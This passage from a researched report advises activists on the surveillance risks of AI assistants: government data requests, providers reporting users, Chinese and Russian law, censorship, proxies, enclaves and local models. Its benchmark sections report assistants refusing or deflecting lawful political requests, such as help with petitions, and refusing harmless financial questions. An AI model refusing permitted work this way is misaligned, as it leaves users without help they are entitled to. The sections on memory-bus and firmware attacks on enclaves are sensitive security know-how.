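| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75; disclosed in 62 (83%) | 224; disclosed in 146 (65%) | 10; disclosed in 1 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2; disclosed in 2 | 20; disclosed in 7 (35%) | 0 |

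Content requests to OpenAI rose eighteenfold in two years. Part of that increase must come from user growth, and part from police learning that the company has useful data and will answer a proper order. OpenAI received 75 content requests in late 2025, about one for every eleven million weekly users. That makes the risk negligible for most people, but an activist can infer very little from this rate because prosecutors don't pick their targets at random.

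OpenAI disclosed content in most cases, but that rate doesn't measure how willing it is to resist requests. Its policy requires a warrant or equivalent from American police, and a company has few grounds for resisting a properly drafted warrant. Google notes about its own figures that a request can produce nothing because the company objected or because it had no matching data, and the same presumably applies to OpenAI's remaining cases.

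A dissident most needs to know which governments requested data, but OpenAI's reports up to December 2025, its 2026 summary and Anthropic's report don't name them. All 146 content requests could have come from American police, or thirty could have come from Turkey. Google publishes figures by country, but they combine Gmail, YouTube and its other services, so they don't show which governments requested Gemini chats.

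### From a known text to an unknown account

So far the prosecutor has had an email address, but American investigators have shown that a few lines of a conversation can be enough. Brewster (2025), in *USA*, reported the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data after a court in Maine unsealed it. Homeland Security Investigations was looking for the administrator of a group of websites with child sexual abuse material. According to heise online's *Precedent*, the investigation had been running since 2019 and covered at least 15 sites with 300,000 users or more.

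The administrator told an undercover agent in a chat that he used ChatGPT, and pasted in some examples. In one prompt, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. In another exchange, ChatGPT wrote a poem in the style of Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A." The agents included these texts in the warrant and asked OpenAI for the account behind them, along with its other conversations, names, addresses and payment data. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, whose contents aren't public.

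The agents turned out not to need it. They identified the administrator from remarks he had made to the undercover agent, including that he had lived in Germany for seven years and that his father had served in Afghanistan. The case is now known as United States v. Hoehner.

Investigators usually use a warrant to find evidence about a suspect, but they used the Hoehner warrant to find the author of a text. Lawyers worry about such "reverse" searches because they can sweep in innocent people, as when police ask Google for everyone who searched for a certain address. Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, thinks the Hoehner warrant was narrow enough because it covered only an account that had entered one specific prompt and received two long, distinctive answers, which made a false match very unlikely. She is more worried about later warrants, including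 ones aimed at protesters, and asks whether OpenAI would fight them.

Damien Diggs, a former US attorney, also expects "a lot more warrants" of this kind, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025).

A request narrow enough to protect bystanders could still expose an activist. If he publishes his English statement exactly as ChatGPT wrote it, a government could copy the text from a website and ask OpenAI which account received it, without knowing his name or email address. The government would still have to get past the legal barriers, and OpenAI requires that a request "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". But a distinctive 200-word text probably meets that requirement, since only one account is likely to have received it.

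Nobody outside OpenAI knows how well it can search its logs or how far back. Pfefferkorn infers from the spreadsheet that OpenAI's search capabilities are considerable. If the activist rewrites the text before publishing it, an exact search won't find the chat, though a search for similar wording might. Neither search will find a chat that OpenAI has already erased. No public case shows a government using this method against a dissident, but it suits police who have an anonymous text and no suspect.

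### When the provider goes to the police

Providers also report users without being asked. In September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. Investigators wrote that Anthropic's automated monitoring picked up the messages and passed them to human reviewers, who alerted law enforcement (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). Deputies arrested her at home, and prosecutors charged her with a felony over the threat. She said she used AI like a diary.

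Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to share personal data with police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Because it includes property, this is broader than OpenAI's emergency rule, which covers only death and serious physical injury. A reviewer could see a threat of serious harm to property in a group's discussion of pulling down a dictator's statue, even though the group isn't threatening anybody's life.

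The same month, Anthropic's reports led police to two 17-year-olds in Pakistan. Geo News' *Chatbot that called FBI* (2026) gives the investigators' version. A student in Karachi told Claude over several days that he planned to kill a police officer's son who had insulted his father. Claude's safety system flagged the chat, and Anthropic reported it to the FBI, which informed the Pakistani authorities. Pakistan's cybercrime agency, the NCCIA, traced the student, who said he had been researching a story. Officers also questioned his father. They found no evidence of a crime and couldn't prosecute, but they are still watching the student.

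The other student, from Bahawalpur, allegedly put methanol in his father's food and asked Claude why it hadn't worked. Anthropic also reported this to the FBI, which passed it to the NCCIA. The father forgave the boy, and a court granted him bail. Geo News reports that he had also used Grok and ChatGPT, but that only Anthropic alerted the FBI.

A provider has good reason to report a user's messages if it believes they describe a poisoning. Geo News reports that OpenAI flagged the account of a school-shooting suspect in Canada months before the attack, in which eight people died, but did not tell the police. Providers are likely to report more often after a case like that, and most of the people they save will have no connection to politics.

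But the reports in the Pakistani cases reached Pakistan without the treaty request or American judge's approval that a prosecutor's request would have needed. Anthropic judged how dangerous the messages were, and the FBI then decided to tell Pakistan. Geo News quotes from both students' chats, so investigators evidently had some of the text, either from Anthropic through the FBI or from the students' own devices. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose, but it doesn't control what the FBI does with a report it receives.

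A provider's reports to the police could do serious harm in a country that treats peaceful protest as terrorism. A Saudi court, for example, convicted Abdulrahman al-Sadhan under terrorism law and jailed him for his satirical posts. A provider applies its own definition of harm, so it wouldn't report a request to translate a protest leaflet merely because the local police call the organisers terrorists. No public case shows a provider reporting peaceful activism to a repressive government. The danger is in messages that look violent to someone who doesn't know the context.

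An activist sends many messages that can look like threats of violence. He may paste in testimony in which an officer threatens to kill a witness, or ask for help with a short story about an assassination. On the night of his colleague's arrest, he may write that he could strangle the police chief. A human reviewer would probably see that the testimony isn't a threat by the user. The angry sentence is harder to judge, because the reviewer has to weigh a small chance of a real attack against a danger to the user that isn't visible in the chat.

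If the reviewer reports the activist and the FBI passes the report on, the local police receive a foreign agency's warning about a man they already call a terrorist. They may learn his name and, from the rest of the chat, whom he has been interviewing. Unlike the student in Karachi, who could explain himself to officers who had nothing against him, the activist would have to answer to the force that his statement accuses.

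## Assistants run from inside the repressive country

A prosecutor who wants an activist's ChatGPT log has to persuade an American company or an American judge. If the activist had used an assistant from a company in his own country, the prosecutor could send an officer to the company with a letter. China and Russia are useful examples because both have large AI companies and have written rules for them.

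### What Chinese law requires of a provider

Signing up for a Chinese assistant usually gives the authorities a way to find out the user's name. China's 2022 rules on AI-generated content require providers to verify users' identities, for example by phone number. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, reports that Chinese assistants commonly text the user a code and accept numbers from only a few countries. Some accept only mainland Chinese numbers, which are linked to identity cards.

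Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to support and assist state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Lawyers disagree about how much this adds to the state's powers. The Beijing State Security Bureau easily obtained Shi Tao's data from Yahoo in 2004, before the law existed. But the duty of secrecy makes a Chinese provider unlikely to warn users about requests for their data, which OpenAI and Google promise to do in most cases.

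China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce content that harms national security or undermines national unity. If a provider discovers that someone is using its service for illegal activity, it must act against the account, keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. Anthropic reported the student in Karachi under its own policy on serious harm, but a Chinese provider has to apply Chinese law, under which a protest leaflet can amount to "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". No report of this kind by a Chinese provider is publicly known.

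### What five Chinese assistants blocked and recorded

Ablove and colleagues tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen in March 2025. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they compiled 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 versions. A program asked each question five times, each time opening a new chat, typing at a realistic speed and saving what appeared on the screen. Because the researchers controlled the browser, they could also decrypt its traffic and compare what the company sent with what the user saw.

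The answer sent sometimes differed from what the user saw. When the program asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content. This showed that a separate filter had intervened after the model answered.

All five services could block a question before answering it, or withdraw an answer the model had begun to write. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some conversations after searching the web. Blocks on questions were very consistent. For example, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao all blocked the Chinese versions of "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" every time. Blocks on answers depended on what the model wrote, and only 29 of the 349 questions that triggered one did so in all five runs.

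| Assistant | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Data seen going to servers in China |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | The full question, sent with a check that the user is human |
| Kimi | 117 | The chat itself; language and window size |
| DeepSeek | 88 | None directly |
| Qwen | 62 | User and session IDs; language and window size |
| Doubao | 14 | Conversation IDs; the user's country and internet address |

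The address in the DeepSeek entry doesn't show where its chats ended up, because they went first to Cloudflare, an American company that relays traffic for other websites. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy at the time that it stored user data in China. DeepSeek and Kimi also sent user and session IDs to a monitoring service owned by ByteDance, the company behind Doubao. The company's location matters more than the server's, because police in Beijing can order staff there to fetch data from Singapore.

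Doubao also attached a risk number to messages, and Qwen tagged questions it had not blocked with topics such as "Politics" and "Censorship". The study doesn't establish what the companies do with these labels. But anyone with access to them could pick out political conversations without reading the rest, and a user who got a normal answer would have no reason to think the question had been labelled.

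In February 2025 the researchers ran tests on public Wi-Fi in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. They found the same blocking methods and almost entirely the same networks as from their university in the United States. They report no test from mainland China, so they can't say whether users there face stricter filters, and all five services have changed since. Still, a Uyghur exile in Istanbul who opened Doubao's website at the time should have expected it to filter her questions and send her internet address to China.

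### The FSB and Yandex's Alice

The most popular assistant in Russia is domestic. www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's Alice had a 67 per cent share in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 29 per cent for DeepSeek and 7 per cent for ChatGPT. The figures come from the analytics arm of Beeline, a mobile operator. If they are based on network traffic, they probably understate ChatGPT's share, because its Russian users mostly connect through VPNs.

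A Russian who chooses DeepSeek over Alice puts his prompts out of the FSB's direct reach, but the Chinese government, which is on good terms with Moscow, could obtain them. There is no public evidence on whether China would share them with Russia.

In June 2025 a Moscow court fined Yandex 10,000 roubles (about €107) for refusing to give the FSB round-the-clock remote access to data from the smart home system that its assistant, Alice, controls. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian tech giant fined for refusing to grant FSB round-the-clock access* (2025) calls it the first known case of its kind. According to www1.ru (2025), the FSB wanted user IDs, registration and login data, and any changes to the linked phone number or email address. The FSB could use such data to identify the person behind an anonymous conversation.

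Alice may not be safe from the FSB even though Yandex refused the agency access. The court found that the FSB had not received access to the extent the rules required, so it may already have had some. Yandex may also have refused partly to save money. An information security specialist quoted in The Moscow Times' *FSB Seeks 24/7 Access to Yandex Smart Home System* (2025) said that small fines cost companies less than setting up the access. The same court had reportedly fined Yandex similar amounts for refusing access to its location service and private chats. Yandex has not commented on these cases, and it is unclear whether the FSB later got the access it wanted.

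### What Yandex hands over

Yandex complies with most individual government requests for user data. It received 74,227 in the second half of 2025 and refused 9,959, or 13 per cent, according to its *Transparency Report*. In all of 2024 it received 77,979 and met 57,434, according to The New Times' *«Yandex» in 2024 satisfied almost 60 thousand requests from authorities* (2025).

The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *“Yandex” Leaks Information About Its Users to russia’s Authorities* (2025) reports that Yandex disclosed user data to the Russian authorities 42,300 times in the first half of 2025. Ukraine is not a neutral source on a Russian company, but the figure comes from Yandex's own report. If Yandex met every request it didn't refuse in the second half of the year, it made about 106,600 disclosures in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024.

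Almost 70 per cent of the requests in late 2025 concerned taxis and other transport. Another 4,618 concerned email and 1,968 concerned Yandex ID, the account that people use across the company's services. Yandex does not list Alice separately. It says that requests about most of its services relate to Yandex ID data, so the Yandex ID figure may include requests about Alice.

The taxi requests matter to Alice users too. If an activist uses one account for Alice, taxis and food deliveries, police can link her prompts to her home address and the ride she took on the night of a meeting.

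The published figures also exclude disclosures under Article 10.1 of Russia's information law, which obliges many online services to store users' communications and make them available to the security agencies. This may be the most important route, but the report doesn't show how much data the FSB gets through it.

Yandex says it needs a court order to disclose private correspondence. It is unclear whether a conversation with Alice counts as correspondence, since no other person takes part. Russian law forbids the company from telling users about requests for their data. If it refuses a valid request, it risks a fine, a suspension of its business or even criminal charges against its chief executive.

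### What the 2026 AI law leaves for users

An early draft of Russia's AI law would have made users answerable for improper use. The March 2026 version required them to use AI only for purposes that are legal in Russia and barred them from bypassing a model's built-in controls. T-invariant pointed out that an ordinary user may not know that the information they request is banned. The draft also made developers liable for illegal output they should have foreseen.

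The president signed a narrower law in July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). It covers only large general-purpose models, with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's answers). Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that lawmakers removed the detailed rules on who is liable for what. Under a general clause that remains, people and companies that develop, deploy or use large models can be liable for breaking the law or its regulations. But sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) notes that the authorities have not yet set any penalties. Neither law firm lists a remaining requirement that users ask only lawful questions.

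For now, the AI law gives police few grounds to charge an ordinary user, though later regulations could change that. Other laws still apply, including the fine for deliberately searching for extremist material, which no court is known to have applied to a prompt.

The law doesn't ban foreign assistants either. But Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, warn that entering personal data into one may count as sending it abroad. Organisations must report such transfers to Roskomnadzor, the state internet regulator and censor. A Russian human rights group that uploads witness interviews to ChatGPT may therefore have to either report this to Roskomnadzor or break the rule.

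From March 2027, Russia lets developers seek official "sovereign" or "national" status for their models, which brings state support. To qualify, developers must process users' requests and store the data in Russian data centres owned by Russian companies. The model must also pass a check against "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The storage rule keeps the data within reach of Russian courts and police, and no foreign company can refuse them access.

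This changes little for people who already use Alice, but others may lose their choice of assistant because the government can decide where only sovereign or national models are allowed. It will most likely start with state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko think the list could grow. If it does, the only assistant on a state university lecturer's work computer might be one whose logs the FSB can demand. Systems already in use by March 2027 have until September 2032 to switch if they keep their data in Russia.

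### What the assistants refuse

A provider's government also influences what the assistant will write. T-invariant reports that when asked about *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestselling novel targeted by Russia's campaign against "LGBT propaganda", Alice typically replies that it doesn't know enough about the book, although indirect questions can get substantive answers. Yandex evidently filters the answers, which is cheaper than retraining the model whenever the state bans another book or names another "foreign agent". T-invariant gives examples but no refusal rate.

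*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested Chinese and American models on 216 lawful, nonviolent political requests, written in matching versions that differed only in the cities and the name of the government. Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 together refused 86 per cent of the English requests set in China, but only 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy. Four American models refused 23 per cent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. Kimi offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but referred the user to official channels when the same request was set in China.

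Averaged across all settings, the Chinese models refused 60 per cent of requests for help with organising people and 33 per cent of requests for help with expressing an opinion. They refused more than half of the organising requests even when the aim was to support the government. An activist in Shanghai who wants help with a petition will usually have to find it elsewhere.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models refused less openly. They deflected the request, for example with heavily qualified advice, in 23 per cent of answers, compared with 2 per cent in English. A user may notice a deflection less easily than a refusal and end up with a weaker text than they asked for.

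In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts about 50 uncontroversial facts and 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs. The table shows how often the models wrote a post without weakening the claim.

| Model | Uncontroversial facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
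| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, did better on the critical claims than either American model in the table. The developer's nationality is therefore only a rough guide to what a model will write.

### A Chinese app and a Chinese model

The DeepSeek app and a DeepSeek model running on the user's own device carry very different risks, which are easy to confuse because the company, app and models share a name. The app sends each prompt to the company. An open-weight model running on the user's device doesn't, so the company has no chat log to give to Chinese intelligence. The same is true of the open-weight versions of Qwen and Kimi.

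Running the model elsewhere also avoids the filters in the company's own service. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, used such a filter to block 55 of the 200 requests critical of China in Quelle and colleagues' test. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions about company reports through Moonshot's service but answered all of them through another company's. Eight of the 20 were about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese liquor maker whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Another six were about Nintendo and were apparently refused by mistake.

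But a downloaded model may keep the censorship it learned in training. Moonshot's filter accounts for only some of Kimi K3's failures in Quelle and colleagues' test. In roughly half of the 200 cases, the request got past the filter but the model still refused it or weakened the claim.

Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, ran a compressed Qwen model on a single consumer graphics card, without using the company's service. The model still refused some questions about the 1989 crackdown and affirmed in both simplified and traditional Chinese that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, treats Taiwan's constitutional position as correct, which affects the sovereignty scores but not the refusals about 1989.

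This censorship can also spread to other models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, a 2026 benchmark study, cites research showing that models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 picked up its censorship. A small model with an unfamiliar name may therefore be censored in the same way.

The language of the request can matter as much as the model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English. Choosing an American model doesn't fully solve the problem, because Ko found a similar effect in one from Nvidia. That model gave a 91 per cent probability that "Taiwan is part of the PRC" is true when the statement was written in the simplified characters used in mainland China, and 6 per cent when it was written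 in the traditional characters used in Taiwan.

How a Chinese model answers questions about Taiwan hardly matters to a Belarusian activist writing about an arrest in Minsk. A Uyghur or Tibetan writer has more reason to be careful. She could first have the model translate an already public paragraph on her subject and compare the translation with the original line by line.

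## Choosing where the model runs

An activist who doesn't want any company to hold both his name and his drafts can choose where the model runs. With an ordinary account, the provider receives his text along with data that identify him. A proxy service forwards his prompt to the provider without identifying him. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a processor designed to stop the server's operator from reading the data inside. A local model runs on his own device.

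The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #5* (2025) ranks local models as the strongest of the three alternatives to an ordinary account, followed by enclaves and then proxies. This ranking makes sense for limiting what companies can see, but less sense for a police raid, because a local model can leave the whole conversation on the seized laptop.

### Hiding the sender behind a proxy

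Suppose the activist sends his draft through PayPerQ, a proxy that gives access to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. PayPerQ forwards the text to OpenAI under its own name, along with its other customers' requests. OpenAI doesn't receive his internet address, email address or card number. According to HRF, PayPerQ accepts bitcoin, requires no account and works "without revealing user information".

That last claim goes too far, because the text itself can reveal the user. The draft contains the neighbour's name, and the activist's too if he signs the statement. Mixing his question with other people's doesn't remove those names. Chat programs normally resend the earlier conversation with each new message, so OpenAI can read the whole exchange in order.

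A proxy can still separate a user's conversations from each other. If the chemistry teacher started a new chat for her quiz and another for the toast for her sister, and the proxy didn't attach a customer number, the two would reach OpenAI without a shared account.

PayPerQ, however, handles the readable text and sees the address it came from, and it could store both. HRF doesn't mention how long PayPerQ keeps prompts or where the company is based, both of which Access Now's helpline asks before adopting any tool. Until the activist has the answers, he is trusting a small company he knows little about instead of a large one whose policies he can read.

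A prosecutor would probably need two legal demands to identify the activist, one to OpenAI and one to PayPerQ. If the prosecutor gave OpenAI the wording of a published statement, as American agents did in the Hoehner case, OpenAI could at best name PayPerQ as the customer. PayPerQ would then have to produce its own records, and if it keeps none, the prosecutor could trace the statement no further. If it does keep records, the activist has gained some delay and perhaps a second set of lawyers to contest the demand, though a small company may be less willing to pay to fight it.

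HRF also recommends Routstr, a proxy built on a protocol that no government or company can shut down. This is useful where the state blocks assistants, but it doesn't necessarily keep users' messages private.

### What a bitcoin payment gives away

HRF favours services that take bitcoin because a card payment carries the user's name. Bitcoin keeps the subscription off their bank statement, but ordinary bitcoin payments stay permanently on a public ledger. The ledger shows addresses (long strings of characters) instead of names.

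Most people buy their first coins from an exchange, and many exchanges demand a passport. The exchange can then connect an activist's name to a wallet address, and the ledger shows where the coins went next. If investigators know which addresses belong to the AI service, they can trace the payment from the activist to the service. Even without the ledger, the timing may be enough to link the activist to an anonymous account, for example if he bought $20 of bitcoin at noon and the account received $20 of credit ten minutes later.

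Lightning, a network built on top of bitcoin, keeps individual small payments off the public ledger, but if a company runs the activist's Lightning wallet, that company can see the payments. Coins bought from a friend for cash leave a weaker trail, though the friend knows about the purchase. In China, which bans cryptocurrency trading, buying coins to hide a subscription may be riskier than having the subscription. It is often simpler to use a free service or an account that a colleague abroad pays for, although the colleague's name will be on the bill.

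### How a sealed server answers a prompt

Maple, Tinfoil and Confer are chat services that run open-weight models in enclaves. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, set out the basic procedure, and Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* explains how a commercial service carries it out. If the activist sent his draft to Tinfoil, it would go through these steps:

1. **Measuring the program.** When the server starts, its processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing a single line of the program would change the fingerprint. The processor signs the result with a key tied to the chip, which produces an attestation report.
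2. **Checking the report.** Before sending anything, the activist's app downloads the report and checks that the signature leads back to the chip's maker. It also compares the fingerprint with the one Tinfoil has published for its open-source code, in a public log that nobody can quietly edit. This check is called remote attestation.
3. **Exchanging keys.** The program in the enclave creates two matching keys. The public one scrambles messages, and only the private one, which never leaves the enclave, can unscramble them. The report is tied to the public key, so the app can tell that it belongs to the enclave and not to some other machine along the way.
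4. **Sending the draft.** The app encrypts the draft for the enclave. Tinfoil's other servers can pass it along but can't read it.
5. **Answering.** The program decrypts the draft inside the enclave, and the model reads it and writes a shorter version as ordinary text. The enclave encrypts the answer, and the activist's app decrypts it.

Large models need graphics chips as well as a main processor, so Tinfoil's server also checks that its Nvidia chips are in a protected mode, and does not start if they aren't. The enclave's own disks are read-only, and by default it keeps nothing after a restart. These protections slow the model only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown from one part of the protection at under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

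Remote attestation lets the activist check which program is running, but somebody still has to read that program and judge whether it is safe. If a court forced Tinfoil to publish a version that copied users' prompts, the new fingerprint would match the new code and his app might accept it. An expert could find the change in the public log, but perhaps a week after the activist had sent his draft.

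Small mistakes in the procedure can have serious consequences. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes such a mistake in the system behind WhatsApp's private AI features. Before the audit, the attestation report included neither a timestamp nor a random number from the user's device, so an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have saved its report and keys and impersonated the enclave indefinitely.

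### Breaking the seal for under $1,000

Enclaves encrypt their data in the server's memory, but on current server chips, the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted result. Someone who can watch the memory can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits between a memory module and its socket and records the data passing through. They spent less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They extracted the secret key behind a fully updated Intel server's attestation reports, which let them sign false reports. In one test, an AI chat program passed Nvidia's check while running with no protection.

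If someone did this to the activist's service, his app would accept the report as valid and encrypt the draft for the attacker. The attacker would need physical access to a suitable server and a way to redirect the activist's connection to a machine they control. The service's operator or data centre could arrange both, but a police force in another country would find it much harder.

Intel and AMD don't promise that their chips will prevent physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't correct the memory encryption with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic. Some services now check that a server is in a known data centre. This stops a hobbyist from carrying out the attack on a server at home, but the user still has to trust the data centre.

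Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, needed no soldering to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with the company's current enclave design. They used an old flaw to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited missing write protection on the fuses that store secrets. With the root secret, an attacker can forge reports for any firmware version, including the latest. The attack requires full control of the server and its firmware, which a cloud operator already has but an outsider would have to gain.

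AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That doesn't help a user whose service still rents servers with Milan processors, and Shen and Qin have published working code for the attack. An activist can ask a service which processors it uses and avoid it if it runs on Milan.

### How far the comparison with Signal holds

Maple and Tinfoil process chats in an enclave, a sealed-off part of a server run by or for the company. The program in the enclave must read the chats to answer them, although HRF tells activists that both services encrypt chats "from end to end so that only the user can read them". HRF also says that models in such environments don't send user data to a central company server. The data do go to a server run by or for the company, but the enclave protects them by isolating them from the rest of it.

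With Signal, messages are readable only on the phones of the people talking. Knodel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the security of this encryption and that of an enclave are incomparable. Encryption between phones depends mainly on mathematical problems that are hard to solve and on sound software, whereas an enclave depends on the chip's design and on everyone who made, assembled and installed it. Widely used encryption had by then largely withstood decades of scrutiny, but researchers kept finding flaws in enclaves. Signal does use an enclave to work out which of a user's contacts have the app, but not to read messages.

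Calling such a service "end-to-end encrypted" is therefore defensible if the enclave counts as one of the ends, but the term misleads an activist who takes it to mean "as safe as Signal". An enclave is still a large improvement over ChatGPT, because a curious employee can't simply open the chat and the company has no readable log to hand over if it receives a court order.

### What Tinfoil, Maple and Confer still know

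A company that can't read a conversation can still learn a lot about it. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* includes account and billing data, the user's internet address and the timing of traffic in its list of what the company can see. Tinfoil's privacy policy adds names and email addresses. Companies such as Stripe and Apple process the payments.

After each answer, Tinfoil's enclave also sends the company a billing record. The record lists the time, the model, the key that identifies the account, and the length of the prompt and answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A legal demand might reveal that the activist's account sent a text of about 300 words at 23:10 and got about 200 back. If an unsigned statement of 200 words appeared at midnight, the record would give investigators a useful lead to the activist.

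Tinfoil's chat service also runs a safety check inside the enclave. If a conversation breaks the rules, the company receives a warning flag and the conversation's ID, attached to the user's account. The text and the type of violation stay in the enclave. This exposes far less than human review at an ordinary provider, but an activist whose testimony describes torture may still have his account flagged.

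Maple is the better choice for someone who needs to hide his name from the service. Since late 2025, users have been able to register with a random ID and a password and pay in bitcoin, according to the newsletter that ranks the three arrangements. Registration doesn't reveal the activist's name, but unless he uses a VPN or Tor, his internet address can still be traced to his flat, so HRF overstates the protection when it calls such accounts "completely anonymous". Maple also stores encrypted chats on its servers so that users can open them on other devices, which means police who get into a logged-in phone can open them.

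Confer was created by Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of Signal, which gives it some credibility, but its enclave doesn't protect users in the same way as an encrypted messenger. In January 2026, it required an email address or a Google login (Johannsen, 2026, *Confer is an AI chatbot with end-to-end encryption*). Anyone who signs in with Google reveals to Google that they use Confer.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot* explains that Confer encrypts chats with a key stored on the user's device. Users log in with a passkey, which protects well against fake websites. But many phones release a passkey when they recognise the owner's face, and police can force that, as they did with the student in Jordan. Before a protest or a border crossing, it is safer to turn off face recognition and use a long passcode.

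The Foundation also warns that Confer's free model may decline questions censored in China. According to a forum thread, *Confer*, free users in early 2026 were limited to 20 messages a day and five active chats, and full access cost roughly $35 a month. Someone who shortens one statement a week doesn't need to pay.

### How much memory a local model needs

A local model avoids all these companies, but it has to fit in the device's working memory. The calculation is simple:

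memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish models with 16 bits for each parameter. Users can download compressed versions that round each parameter to about 4 bits, which cuts the memory needed to a quarter but makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, a model with 4 billion parameters needs 4 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 2 billion bytes, or 2 gigabytes (GB).

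| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Device for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | Phone with 8 GB |
| 12 billion | 24 GB | 6 GB | Laptop with 16 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | Laptop with 32 GB |
| 1,000 billion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | Server |

The operating system, other apps and the conversation also need memory, and the conversation needs more as it grows. A phone with 8 GB therefore can't run a model that needs 7 GB. The bottom row is about the size of Kimi K2, one of the large Chinese open-weight models. An activist who wants to use a model like that without an ordinary account has to use an enclave or a proxy.

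For laptops, HRF recommends Ollama and LM Studio, which are free. Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #6* (2026) describes a training video in which HRF's technical lead, Justin Moon, taught the exiled Burmese activist Win Ko Ko Aung to use Ollama. For phones, HRF suggests Atomic Chat and PocketPal, whose code anyone can inspect, and Locally AI, whose code is closed.

Ollama also offers larger models that run on its own servers, so having the program installed doesn't guarantee that a prompt stays on the device. The easiest check is to turn off the Wi-Fi and ask a harmless question. If the model still answers, it is running locally. Staying offline for the real work also prevents the program from sending anything.

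The internet provider may notice a download of several gigabytes from a site that hosts AI models. A friend can bring the file on a USB stick instead.

### What a small model can translate and draft

For translation, the most relevant small models are probably Google's TranslateGemma family, which come in sizes of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Google reported that the 12-billion version outperformed its own general-purpose 27-billion model on a test covering 55 languages. This is encouraging because the 12-billion version fits on an ordinary laptop. But Google ran the test itself and scored it automatically, and a model with a good average can still perform poorly in a less widely spoken language.

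Merali's experiment with professional translators gives a rough estimate of how much time and quality users lose with a weaker model. If a local model were trained with a hundredth of the computing power used to train a leading model, a job that takes an hour with the leading model would take about 78 minutes with the local one. The translation's grade would fall by about 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move a translator from the middle of the group to about the 36th percentile. The real loss may be smaller, because developers have become much better at training small models since the experiment.

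Laptop models compare more favourably with leading models at drafting. The time savings that Noy and Zhang measured came from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and the better laptop models of 2026 are probably at least as good at short texts. An activist who wants a 300-word statement cut to 200 may see little difference from a leading model. The gap is likely to matter more when working through a hundred interviews, which can exceed both the laptop's memory and the small model's ability to keep track of them. A Chinese model may also avoid subjects that Beijing censors.

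Cost is a problem only if the group has to buy a new laptop. Setup takes an evening for someone comfortable with installing software.

### When police take the laptop

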